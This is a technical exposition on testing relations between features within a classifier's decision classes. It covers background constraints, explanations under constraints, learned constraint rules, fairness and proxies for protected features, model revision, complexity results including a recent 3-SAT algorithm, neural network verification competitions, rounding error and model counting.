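The comparison with the records works because a sample acts like a very strict background constraint. Cooper and Amgoud point out that an explanation computed from a sample is an ordinary explanation under the artificial constraint that no other inputs exist. A relation computed from a sample is likewise an ordinary relation under that constraint. This is why "has a guarantor" and "over 60" were incompatible in the earlier sample of four approved applicants but not in the whole class.

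Step 5 also checks the encoding. Every possible input belongs to some class, so if step 2 finds an input that satisfies r, at least one class must allow r. If all the class queries are unsatisfiable, one of the class formulas is wrong.

Some relations follow only from the classifier and the domain together. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) describes an invented classifier that decides which computer science graduates a company should interview. Its four features record whether a graduate took logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence. Of the 16 possible combinations, only two include knowledge representation and lead to rejection. Both leave out probability and logic, but the school requires one of the two. So no rejected graduate can have taken knowledge representation, although neither the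 classifier nor the course rules alone guarantee this. To detect such relations, the tester runs step 3 again without the background constraint B. If the solver now finds an input, the relation depends on B and may disappear when the course rules change.

### Rejected applicants with a job and a guarantor

For the loan classifier, r is E ∧ G, "employed and has a guarantor". Steps 1 and 2 both find an input, because the example has no encoding or background constraints. Step 3 finds none, so the classifier alone produces the relation. Of the ten rejected inputs examined in step 5, four have both a job and a guarantor, four have neither, and two have a guarantor but no job and no home. None has a job without a guarantor, so the classifier rejects employed applicants exactly when they have a guarantor.

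Step 4 requires training records, which the example has not had so far. Three invented histories lead to different conclusions:

- The bank's form asked only applicants without a job for a guarantor. No record has both, so the learning algorithm had no evidence about the combination and its rejection is a guess.
- Staff asked employed applicants for a guarantor only if something else worried them, such as missed payments, which the four features do not record. Most applicants with both were rejected. The model follows its data, but "has a guarantor" stands in for the missing fact, and the model will wrongly reject a reliable applicant who offers a guarantor without being asked.
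- Staff approved most employed applicants with a guarantor. The model contradicts its own data, so the tester should check the encoding first and then the training.

In the first history, the tester could add E → ¬G to the background constraint, because the form rules out the combination. Step 2 would then attribute the relation to the domain. That attribution is correct only until the bank changes its form, when the classifier will start rejecting real people. Gorji and Rubin's example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together has the same weakness, since medical practice can change. It helps to record whether each constraint comes from a definition, a law or a habit.

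### Explanations under constraints

Researchers have studied background constraints mostly in explanations of single decisions. Gorji and Rubin treat a classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. A set of feature values then explains a decision if it entails B → D, meaning that every possible input with those values is in the class. Using B ∧ D instead may seem natural, but it counts impossible inputs as rejected, and the explanation then needs extra values to exclude them. (A query about relations within a class does use B ∧ D, because it looks for possible members of the class.)

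In the interview example, one successful graduate took probability and artificial intelligence but neither of the other courses. Without constraints, the explanation is "no logic, probability, artificial intelligence". With them, it is "no logic, artificial intelligence", because probability is a prerequisite for artificial intelligence. Gorji and Rubin prove that for every explanation that ignores the constraints, there is one that respects them and is at least as general.

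Cooper and Amgoud show that excluding impossible inputs is not enough, because the constraints can also produce explanations of little value. Some explanations are superfluous. Suppose a classifier returns 1 exactly when feature 1 is 0, and feature 1 can be 1 only if feature 2 is 1. For the input (0, 0), "feature 2 is 0" guarantees the output only because it forces feature 1 to be 0, since the classifier does not use feature 2. Other explanations are redundant. If a classifier accepts anyone who is female or pregnant, and only females can be pregnant, then "pregnant" explains the acceptance of a pregnant woman but adds nothing to "female".

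There can be very many such explanations. In another of their examples, the classifier returns the value of its last feature, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least about half of the others are 1. With 21 features and a threshold of ten, an input of all 1s has one useful explanation, "feature 21 is 1", and 184,756 others, one for each way to choose ten of the first 20 features.

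Their remedy uses coverage, the set of possible inputs that match an explanation. They define three versions:

- A coverage-based explanation guarantees the decision, and no other explanation that does so covers all the same possible inputs and more.
- A minimal coverage-based explanation also contains no unnecessary values.
- A preferred coverage-based explanation is one representative chosen from all the minimal ones with the same coverage.

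In the examples above, only "feature 1 is 0", "female" and "feature 21 is 1" remain.

This makes the computation harder. Checking that some values guarantee a decision takes one SAT call. Checking the coverage condition means ruling out every more general explanation, and Cooper and Amgoud prove that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Finding a coverage-based explanation takes at most one coverage check per feature, and making it minimal takes up to two more SAT calls per feature. If explanations are computed from a sample of m inputs with n features, finding one of any of the three kinds takes time at most proportional to m²n², but it can conflict with explanations of other decisions.

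The same idea can shorten a list of relations with much less computation. Suppose the classifier excludes two combinations, r and r′, from a class. If B ∧ r′ ∧ ¬r is unsatisfiable, every possible input with r′ also has r, so the relation that excludes r′ is redundant. For example, if the loan classifier had a feature for full-time work, the relation that excludes "employed" with "has a guarantor" would also exclude "full-time" with "has a guarantor". Each comparison takes one SAT call because both combinations are already on the list.

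### Learning the constraints from data

Writing a background constraint by hand takes expert knowledge. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) extracts one from the training data instead. Its program deletes the class column and treats each feature value as a class to predict. A solver then lists the shortest if-then rules that have no exceptions in the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". A rule with k conditions can take k equivalent forms, and the program keeps only one.

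The experiments used 62 datasets, made from 24 public ones by dividing numeric features into intervals in different ways. The method found about 2,100 rules per dataset on average and took less than 30 seconds on 59 of the 62. On held-out records, the rules were right 99% of the time on average.

Yu and colleagues then added the rules, limited to five conditions each, to the solver queries that explain three kinds of trained model. On four of the datasets, the average size of the smallest abductive explanation changed as follows:

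| Dataset | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarized neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

Contrastive explanations, which list features whose change can alter the output, became longer with constraints. For the decision list on the income data, the smallest explanation grew from 1.00 to 1.60 features on average, and for the boosted trees from 1.10 to 2.13. Without constraints, changing one feature is often enough to alter the output, but the changed data may describe someone who cannot exist, such as an unmarried husband.

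The rules also changed how often explanations from popular heuristic methods were judged correct. For decision lists, the share judged correct rose from 49% to 92% for SHAP, from 24% to 74% for Anchors and from 6% to 31% for LIME. The explanations stayed the same, but the rules excluded many of the inputs that had refuted them.

### When a learned constraint is an accident

These improvements are real only if the rules are true of the domain, and a rule without exceptions in the data may be a sampling accident. To illustrate their method, Yu and colleagues take from six records the rule that a man whose relationship is "not in family" is separated. Only one of the records describes such a man, and a man who never married could also live outside a family. The rule shortens an explanation, but the weaker claim that such a man is not married would be enough.

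Rules that are accurate on average can still cause this problem, because the solver applies them all at once. If each of 2,000 rules fails on 1% of records, the average record breaks 20 of them. The failures may be concentrated in a few unusual people's records, but the combined constraint excludes all of those records.

The danger is greater for the diagnostic procedure. If no training record has both a job and a guarantor, the program will learn E → ¬G. Step 2 will then attribute the relation to the domain and hide the gap in the data that the procedure should reveal.

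Yu and colleagues offer two safeguards. The first is to test the rules on held-out records and drop those that fail too often. This catches rules that held only by chance, though a rule with no violation in 300 records can still fail almost 1% of the time. It does not catch a gap that affects all the records, such as one caused by the bank's form. The second safeguard is to report which rules an explanation used. Their program removes one rule at a time and checks whether the remaining rules still support the explanation. If they do, it discards the rule for good. A person then has to judge only the few rules left.

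The second safeguard also works for relations within a class. The tester first runs steps 2 and 3 with only the constraints that experts have confirmed. If a relation holds only after adding learned rules, the tester reduces these rules to the ones the relation needs and asks an expert whether anyone could break them. For E → ¬G, the answer is yes.

### What makes a relation unintended

The procedure can trace a relation to the model, but it cannot determine whether anyone wanted it. That requires a stated intention, which the tester can translate into logic and compare with the classifier. Suppose a written policy requires approval for applicants who satisfy a condition M and rejection for those who satisfy a condition R, and the classifier excludes the combination r from the approved class. There are three cases:

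- If B ∧ r ∧ ¬R is unsatisfiable, the policy requires the rejection of everyone with r, and the relation is intended.
- If B ∧ r ∧ M is satisfiable, the solver returns an applicant whom the policy approves and the classifier rejects. The relation violates the policy.
- Otherwise, the policy leaves at least some applicants with r undecided, and the learning algorithm made a choice that the bank did not.

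Testing some intentions requires comparing two applicants. If the bank's policy is that a guarantor must never count against anyone, the tester looks for an approved applicant without a guarantor who would be rejected with one. In the loan example, approved input 1 is such an applicant, so the incompatibility of "employed" and "has a guarantor" reflects a violation of the policy. A policy such as "lend to people who will repay" cannot be tested, because no feature records future repayment. The bank should write down its intention before the search, because it is easy to invent a reason for almost any relation afterward.

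### Proxies for protected features

One such intention, found in anti-discrimination rules, is that a decision should not depend on protected features such as sex or race. Liu and Lorini call a decision biased if some possible input has the same unprotected features but gets a different output. In their hypothetical example, a lender rejects Alice but would accept a man with the same job and housing, so the rejection is biased. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when it has a contrastive explanation containing only protected features. Their definition follows an earlier one in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020), where a classifier is biased if it can make at least one biased decision.

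This definition can miss bias that works through a proxy, an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected one. For example, a lender might reject everyone from the northern district, where all members of one ethnic group live and nobody else does. Its classifier doesn't use ethnicity, so the test finds no bias, although the lender rejects the whole group.

Constraints can even hide direct use of a protected feature. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that denies a bonus to all women in a country where only women can take three months of parental leave. No man can have the same unprotected features as a woman who has taken this leave, so no pair of inputs can prove that the decision about her is biased.

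They therefore judge a decision by its minimal explanations, leaving out any that a more general explanation covers. The decision is unfair if every remaining explanation contains a protected feature. "Took parental leave" guarantees that the woman gets no bonus, but "female" covers more people, so only "female" counts and the decision is unfair. Without the coverage condition, "took parental leave" would also count, and the decision would look fair because that explanation contains no protected feature.

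"Lives in the north" and "belongs to the group" cover exactly the same people. If either condition can explain a decision, Cooper and Bousdira call the decision existentially fair, because it has an explanation without protected features, but not universally fair, because another explanation includes one. The choice between the two standards depends on whether the lender has a legitimate reason to use the district, so logic alone cannot settle it.

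Several harmless features can also combine into a proxy. In another of their examples, an adoption agency uses three facts: whether the child is of the same race as the first parent, whether the child is of the same race as the second parent, and whether the parents are of the same race. The example treats only the last as an unfair basis for a decision. The agency accepts a couple if both parents match the child, or if neither does but they match each other. If any two of the three facts are true, the third must be too, so this rule accepts exactly the couples of the same race. Comparing the classes reveals this because, with the background constraint, "the parents are of the same race" is true of every accepted couple and false of every rejected one.

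To search for exact proxies, the tester can use Padoa's two-copy query to check whether unprotected features define a protected one, first under the background constraint and then within each class. A single exception breaks the definition, so this test misses a proxy that is right 95% of the time, and finding one requires statistics.

Missing constraints can also cause false alarms. Cooper and Bousdira describe a classifier with separate yes/no features for "male" and "female" that gives a bonus to men who met their goals and to women who met theirs. Changing "male" alone can change the output, but only by creating a person who is both male and female, or neither. They prove that constraints among unprotected features never affect whether a decision has a fair explanation. The constraints that involve protected features therefore matter most in an audit of bias.

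### Responses to a finding

A tester can accept a relation if the domain or a stated policy requires it. The report should include that reason, because the relation will need to be reviewed if the law or policy changes.

If the excluded combination is impossible but the background constraint doesn't rule it out, the tester should add the missing constraint. Existing proofs remain valid because shrinking the set of possible inputs cannot introduce new counterexamples. Existing witnesses may violate the new constraint, so the tester has to check each one against it. Two conditions that were logically independent may also become dependent.

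If the records lack the combination, the bank needs more data. Collecting it can be difficult because a bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and the classifier rejects every employed applicant with a guarantor. The bank would have to approve some of these applicants on a trial basis.

The last option is to revise the model. Liu and Lorini define an operation that assigns a chosen class to every input that satisfies a condition and leaves all other decisions alone. Assigning approval to E ∧ G turns the approval formula of the loan classifier into

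E ∨ (G ∧ O).

The revised classifier approves ten inputs instead of six, and having a guarantor never counts against an applicant. The revision removed the equivalence of "employed" and "no guarantor", but it also removed a relation that nobody had asked to remove: every approved applicant with a guarantor owns a home. The tester should therefore repeat the search after any revision and compare the relations found before and after.

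Belief change theory studies how to revise a body of information when something new contradicts it, including how to choose what else may change. Rago and Martinez (2024) apply it to feedback on classifiers in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*. They represent what is known about a classifier as rules, some for individual inputs and some for general patterns, and a user's correction as another rule. The theory's standard requirements include success, meaning that the revised rules include the correction, and relevance, meaning that old information is removed only if it conflicts with the correction. The change to E ∧ G meets both because it alters only the four decisions in question.

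Rago and Martinez argue that success suits a classifier in development, where a developer's correction should take priority. During evaluation by several people, corrections and existing rules should have similar weight. After deployment, the existing rules should take priority, and the system may accept only part of a correction. They warn that this can introduce bias if that part covers only some of the people concerned. In the loan example, the bank might extend approval only to home owners with a job and a guarantor. An employed applicant who rents would then still lose the loan by naming a guarantor.

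Their paper analyzes the requirements but does not build a revision method. It mentions two earlier methods. Coste-Marquis and Marquis's rectification changes a circuit representing a classifier so that it complies with background knowledge, and a method by Schwind, Inoue and Marquis corrects individual decisions. All three approaches change a logical representation, not the trained model behind it. For a decision tree, a programmer can copy the change into the tree. A neural network needs retraining or a separate rule that overrides its output. Until then, the rules and the deployed model give different outputs for some inputs, and Rago and Martinez suggest measuring how often to decide when to retrain.

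## Limits of scale, accuracy and meaning

### Worst-case cost

NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Logical independence within a class is one of these problems. Its proof consists of four witnesses, and checking it takes four runs of the classifier. Incompatibility and equivalence belong to coNP, which contains the problems in which every "no" answer has such a proof. For both relations, that proof is a single counterexample.

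If the classifier can be any propositional formula, these problems are also as hard as any in their classes. Suppose F is an arbitrary formula, p and q are two new features, and a classifier accepts every input in which p or q is false, and the rest exactly when F is true. The accepted class always contains inputs with only p true, only q true and neither true. It contains an input with both true exactly when F is satisfiable. A program that could decide whether p and q are incompatible, or whether they are logically independent, could therefore solve SAT. This makes incompatibility coNP-complete and logical independence NP-complete. A similar argument works for equivalence if the classifier instead accepts every input in which p and q have the same value, and the rest exactly when F is true.

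Random forests and neural networks can represent any such formula, so the same results apply to them. A single decision tree allows quick checks of conjunctions of literals, but not of arbitrary compound conditions. For a tree that accepts every input, p and q are incompatible exactly when p ∧ q is unsatisfiable, so checking whether they are incompatible means solving SAT.

Unless NP equals coNP, some incompatibilities have no short proof in any format, however good the solver is.

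Finding the shortest condition equivalent to a given one is harder still. It involves deciding whether some condition of limited length agrees with the given one on every member of the class, and even checking a candidate means proving an equivalence. The problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy because "some" comes before "every". It is complete for that level if the conditions are conjunctions joined by "or". ExplAIner queries on decision trees are easier. Arenas and colleagues prove that each can be answered by solving a fixed number of NP problems.

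### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not determine how slow the best algorithm must be. For 3-SAT, which is SAT with three literals in every clause, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which every algorithm takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c > 0. Under a stronger version, SETH, no algorithm for SAT with long clauses can be much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

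Both hypotheses are false. Lance Fortnow explains the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that handles formulas with n variables, m clauses and any fixed clause length in time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another subexponential algorithm. An internal Claude model found the core of this algorithm without human input. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, and both results have computer-checked proofs.

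The exponent in OpenAI's bound eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, but very slowly. The figures here ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms. For n = 65,536, log n is 16 and log log n is 4, so the exponent is n × 4/4 = n, and the bound is no better than trying every assignment. The exponent falls to n/2 only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. The actual algorithm needs even larger inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from its parameters that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a limit far above the size of any input that fits in a computer's memory.

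The theory of lower bounds does change. For example, ETH implied that the obvious way to find k mutually connected nodes in a network of n nodes, which takes time of order n^k, is essentially the best possible. This and many similar results have lost their support, although Fortnow points out that they may still be true. The completeness results for relations within a class are unaffected because they do not assume ETH.

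P versus NP also remains open. The new algorithm solves SAT with clauses of fixed length, but it gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the traveling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Queries about classifiers have the same difficulty. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues encoded an income-predicting binarized neural network as a formula with about 50,000 variables. The data has only twelve features, so if each had eight values, there would be 8¹² = 2³⁶ possible inputs. An algorithm whose exponent was 1% of the number of variables would still take 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, far more than running the network on every input.

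Practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which adds a new clause after every dead end in the search. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL on practical problems. Marques-Silva similarly wrote in 2022 that solver developers test their programs on large practical problems, whereas decades of research on exact exponential algorithms had advanced the theory without a comparable effect on practice.

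### Current scale

In Ji and Darwiche's 2026 experiments on tree ensembles, compiling a forest of 25 to 100 trees took between a few seconds and most of an hour.

*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, describes the usual encoding of neural networks in real arithmetic, with a finite range for every numeric feature. Some specialized verifiers replace the exact formula for a ReLU with a simpler approximation. This speeds up each query but requires extra queries to confirm that the approximation has not changed the answer.

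An explanation that fixes exact numbers, such as a height of 180 cm and an age of 56, applies to hardly anyone else. In *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) widen each number to an interval that still guarantees the output. Earlier work moved the ends of the interval in small steps and called the solver after each one. Their Onestep method finds each end with a single optimization. Widening one feature as far as possible can leave little room to widen the next, so their Twostep method limits the first expansions. They tested both methods on 12 datasets, using linear classifiers and ReLU networks. Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.60% more inputs on average, and took 55.65% longer to compute.

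The annual competition for neural network verifiers tests larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 3,618 tasks, which involved 553 networks. Each task asks whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. An incompatibility query has the same form if the two conditions define the region and the class is the forbidden output. The benchmarks differ greatly in what they cover:

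| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region in each task | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve (safety of controllers) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | All states within fixed bounds | About 90 seconds |
| TLLVerifyBench (artificial networks) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | The whole input square | About 10 minutes |
| SAT ReLU (3-SAT formulas) | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | All values from 0 to 1 | About 100 seconds |
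| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | Part of the possible situations | 116 seconds |
| CIFAR100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet16 (image classification) | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one pixel, several or all pixels of one image | 20 minutes |

A relation within a class is a claim about the whole input space, so the first three benchmarks are the closest comparison. The networks with many inputs and millions of parameters appear only in tasks that cover inputs close to a single image. A tool that succeeds at those tasks may still be unable to prove a relation for every image.

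The SAT ReLU benchmark turns the worst-case argument into actual networks, each built from a random 3-SAT formula. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. Each network has one input per variable. Its first output reaches 1 only if every clause is true, and its second is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. Finding an input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is not positive therefore means satisfying the formula. Because the correct answers are known in advance, the benchmark can also be used to detect faulty verifiers.

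VNN-LIB 2.0 removed one obstacle to the two-copy tests in 2026. The competition's previous specification format could not describe a property that involves two runs of the same network. The new version can, so queries for decision independence and definability can now be written in a standard format.

### Timeouts and unknown answers

Even the winner of the competition, α,β-CROWN, leaves many tasks unresolved. For a benchmark of networks trained to resist small image changes, the benchmark's proposer ran the tool on 60,000 tasks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of them timed out. For two of the networks, the timeouts leave it unclear which is more robust. The tool proved that 66.04% of test images kept their correct label for the first network and 60.28% for a wider one, and it timed out on another 6.58% and 14.33%. The true figure is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the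 first network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one.

A timeout in a search for relations also leaves the question undecided. If the query D ∧ p ∧ q times out, there is no witness, and without one p and q can't be reported as logically independent. Reporting such pairs as independent anyway would probably hide real relations. A solver can find a witness early, but a proof of incompatibility has to cover the whole input space, so true relations may be more common among the timeouts than among the other candidates.

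A tool can also return "unknown" long before its time limit, because many verifiers calculate bounds on a network's output instead of exact values. The ReLU network constructed earlier for the loan example computes h₁ = max(0, e − g) and h₂ = max(0, g + o − e − 1), and approves if their sum is at least 1. To prove that "employed" is equivalent to "no guarantor" among approved applicants, the tool must rule out approval when e and g are equal. If it uses only the ranges of e and g, which each lie between 0 and 1, then e − g could be as large as 1. That would be enough for approval, so the tool returns "unknown". Splitting the query into e = g = 0 and e = g = 1 solves the problem, because in both cases h₁ = 0 and h₂ = max(0, o − 1) = 0. Larger networks can require an enormous number of such splits.

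The competition's scoring discourages guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing gains points on average only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right. Still, not every "unsatisfiable" answer in the competition is backed by a proof. SobolBox, one of the entries, searches for counterexamples by sampling and optimization. If its search suggests that there are none, it returns "unsatisfiable", although its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". A tester who wants proofs needs a tool and settings that can produce them.

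When the solver cannot decide a relation, the tester can still get a partial result by splitting the query by the value of another feature and running each part separately. If the solver proves the relation for home owners but does not finish for the rest, it remains open only for the other applicants. The tester can also use a sample to estimate an upper limit on how often an undecided relation fails, but the report should list this estimate separately from the proofs.

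### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most encodings of neural networks use real arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a property proved for the encoding can fail in the deployed model. In a constructed example, a bank lends to a company exactly when its assets plus its income exceed its debts, all in whole dollars. A solver can prove that, in exact arithmetic, every rejected company has debts at least as large as its assets and income combined.

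Suppose the deployed model uses the 32-bit number format, which is common in neural networks and has 24 binary digits of precision. A company has assets of $16,777,216 (2²⁴), an income of $1 and debts of $16,777,216. Its assets and income add up to 16,777,217, which the format cannot represent, so the computer rounds the sum to 16,777,216. Subtracting the debts leaves 0, and the model rejects the company, which contradicts the proved relation. If the program computed the same formula but subtracted the debts before adding the income, the result would be 1 and the model would approve the loan.

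Rounding has caused trouble in the verification competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the task's limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that widening the limits in this way can give a solution to a task that had none. One tool could then prove that no counterexample exists while another produced an input that counted as one.

In 2026, the organizers required a counterexample's input to satisfy its limits exactly and ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output also met the conditions exactly, the counterexample was correct and refuted any competing claim of a proof. If the output met them only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still got full points, but its answer did not count against a competing proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on inputs very close to a boundary still depends on the software that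 runs the network.

Running the deployed classifier on each witness shows whether the witness is real. A proof that no witness exists needs a safety margin for rounding error. Suppose a network approves an input if its output is at least 1, and rounding never changes the output by more than 0.0001. The tester should then ask the solver for an input that satisfies both conditions and has an exact output of at least 0.9999. If there is none, rounding cannot produce an approved input that violates the relation. The loan network passes this test easily, because its output is exactly 0 for every applicant with both a job and a guarantor.

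It is hard to find a reliable limit on the rounding error, which can build up over many layers. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, computes bounds that remain valid under floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU. Decision trees and binarized networks avoid most of the problem. A decision tree only compares values with thresholds. In a binarized network, the weighted sum of +1s and −1s is a whole number, so "at least 2.3" means the same as "at least 3". Narodytska and colleagues use this to replace each real threshold with an integer without changing the neuron's output.

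### Relations that almost hold

A single counterexample refutes an equivalence, even if the two conditions agree on millions of other inputs. Suppose a classifier with 20 yes/no features approves 524,288 inputs, and "employed" matches "no guarantor" in all but five of them. The solver returns one of the five, so the search discards the relation, although a bank would probably want to know that the two conditions almost always match.

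If there are few exceptions, the solver can list them all. Each time it finds one, the program adds a clause that excludes it and repeats the query. Here the sixth query is unsatisfiable, which proves that the conditions are equivalent apart from the five listed inputs. A person can then check whether those inputs are possible.

Listing becomes impractical when there are thousands of exceptions, but a program can still count them. Model counting determines how many satisfying assignments a formula has. If #F stands for this number, the proportion of the class in which p and q differ is

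#(D ∧ (p ⊕ q)) / #D.

The formulas must include any background constraint, and the count must include each input at most once, whatever the values of the auxiliary variables. Exact counting is #P-complete, and a program that could do it quickly could also quickly solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. Approximate counters are faster, and they always distinguish an exact relation from a near one because their error is multiplicative, which leaves a count of zero unchanged.

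Narodytska and colleagues used approximate counting to check explanations from Anchors. Each explanation is a rule, which might be that the model almost always predicts an income above $50,000 for white men. Anchors estimates the rule's precision, the proportion of matching inputs that get the predicted class. To calculate the precision themselves, the researchers encoded the model, the rule and the set of valid inputs as formulas, then counted the inputs that match the rule and how many of those get the predicted class.

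They did this for binarized networks trained on three datasets, with 300 explanations for each. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99 every time. The table gives the average difference between this figure and the result of counting, first for all inputs that match the rule and then only for those that differ from the explained input in at most half of the remaining features:

| Dataset | Variables in the formula | Clauses | Difference, all matching inputs | Difference, nearby inputs |
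|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 21,000 | 80,000 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 75,000 | 290,000 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult (income) | 50,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On the income data, a rule with a reported precision of 0.99 was right for only about 65% of matching inputs on average. The counter's formal guarantee is too weak to establish this alone. With the settings used, each count has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number, so a ratio of two counts could be off by a factor of more than three. The conclusion therefore depends on the counter's accuracy in practice, and earlier tests had found an error of about 4%.

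Counting also gives every combination of feature values the same weight, however rare among real people. A rule can be precise for actual applicants and still fail on many combinations that hardly ever occur, so part of the difference may come from the choice of inputs. Similarly, the exceptions to a near-equivalence within a class may be a tiny proportion of all inputs but a large proportion of next year's applications. With numeric features, the result also depends on the encoding, because an interval counts as one value whether it covers one year of age or forty.

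When the tester can draw inputs freely, sampling estimates such proportions with less effort than counting. Narodytska and colleagues chose counting because sampling fails when constraints exclude most inputs. Sampling also misses rare exceptions. In the constructed example, a random sample of 300 approved inputs would almost never include any of the five exceptions.

### Pixels and learned concepts

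A solver can treat both "employed" and "pixel 4,317 is brighter than 0.5" as feature conditions, but only the first has a meaning that a bank's staff can discuss. A solver can prove that two pixels are never both bright in images that a network labels as a truck, but nobody could judge from this whether the network has learned something wrong.

Images also lack a usable background constraint. Narodytska and colleagues note that a logical formula for the valid inputs may not exist for such data. Without one, a relation has to hold for every possible image. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, and nearly all of them look like noise, so a counterexample to the relation may be an image that no camera would produce.

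One way around this is to put an image generator in front of the network. A benchmark in the verification competition does this with pictures of a car on the road ahead. The generator takes five numbers, one for the distance to the car and four for the rest of the scene, and a second network estimates the distance from the resulting image. Verifiers treat the two networks as one with five inputs, so they can use a readable condition such as "the car is less than ten meters away". The proof covers only the images the generator can produce, and it assumes that a distance setting of ten meters produces an image of a car ten meters away.

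Sentences raise a similar problem. In another benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. To represent all sentences with the same meaning as a given one, the researchers generate rewordings and take the smallest box that contains all their lists. A verifier can prove that the network gives the same answer throughout the box. However, the box may contain points that match no sentence, or match one with a different meaning, and it may leave out other rewordings.

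A more general approach would be to learn the conditions. A concept detector is a model trained to detect whether an image shows a given concept, such as a wheel. If C₁ and C₂ are the formulas of detectors for wheels and wings, the query D ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ tests whether any image in the class triggers both. The query is well defined, but an "unsatisfiable" result shows only that no image in the class triggers both detectors. Drawing a conclusion about wheels and wings themselves requires knowing how often the detectors miss them. If each detector misses its concept in at most 2% of the images in the class, then at most 4% of the images can show both concepts, because at least one detector must be wrong on each such image. This limit applies only to images like those used to measure the errors.

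Witnesses require the opposite guarantee, that the detectors do not report concepts that are absent. A person can help check this by looking at the image. But the solver may return noise that triggers both detectors, and excluding that image leaves countless others like it. The detectors may also be related in every class, for example because they share most of their layers. Repeating the query without the class formula would reveal this, as it does for relations that come from the encoding.

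For an exact result, each detector would have to be right about every image in the input space. Proving this requires a definition of "shows a wheel" that applies to every possible image, including images of blurred or partly hidden wheels. If such a definition existed as a formula, the tester could put it into the query instead of the detector.
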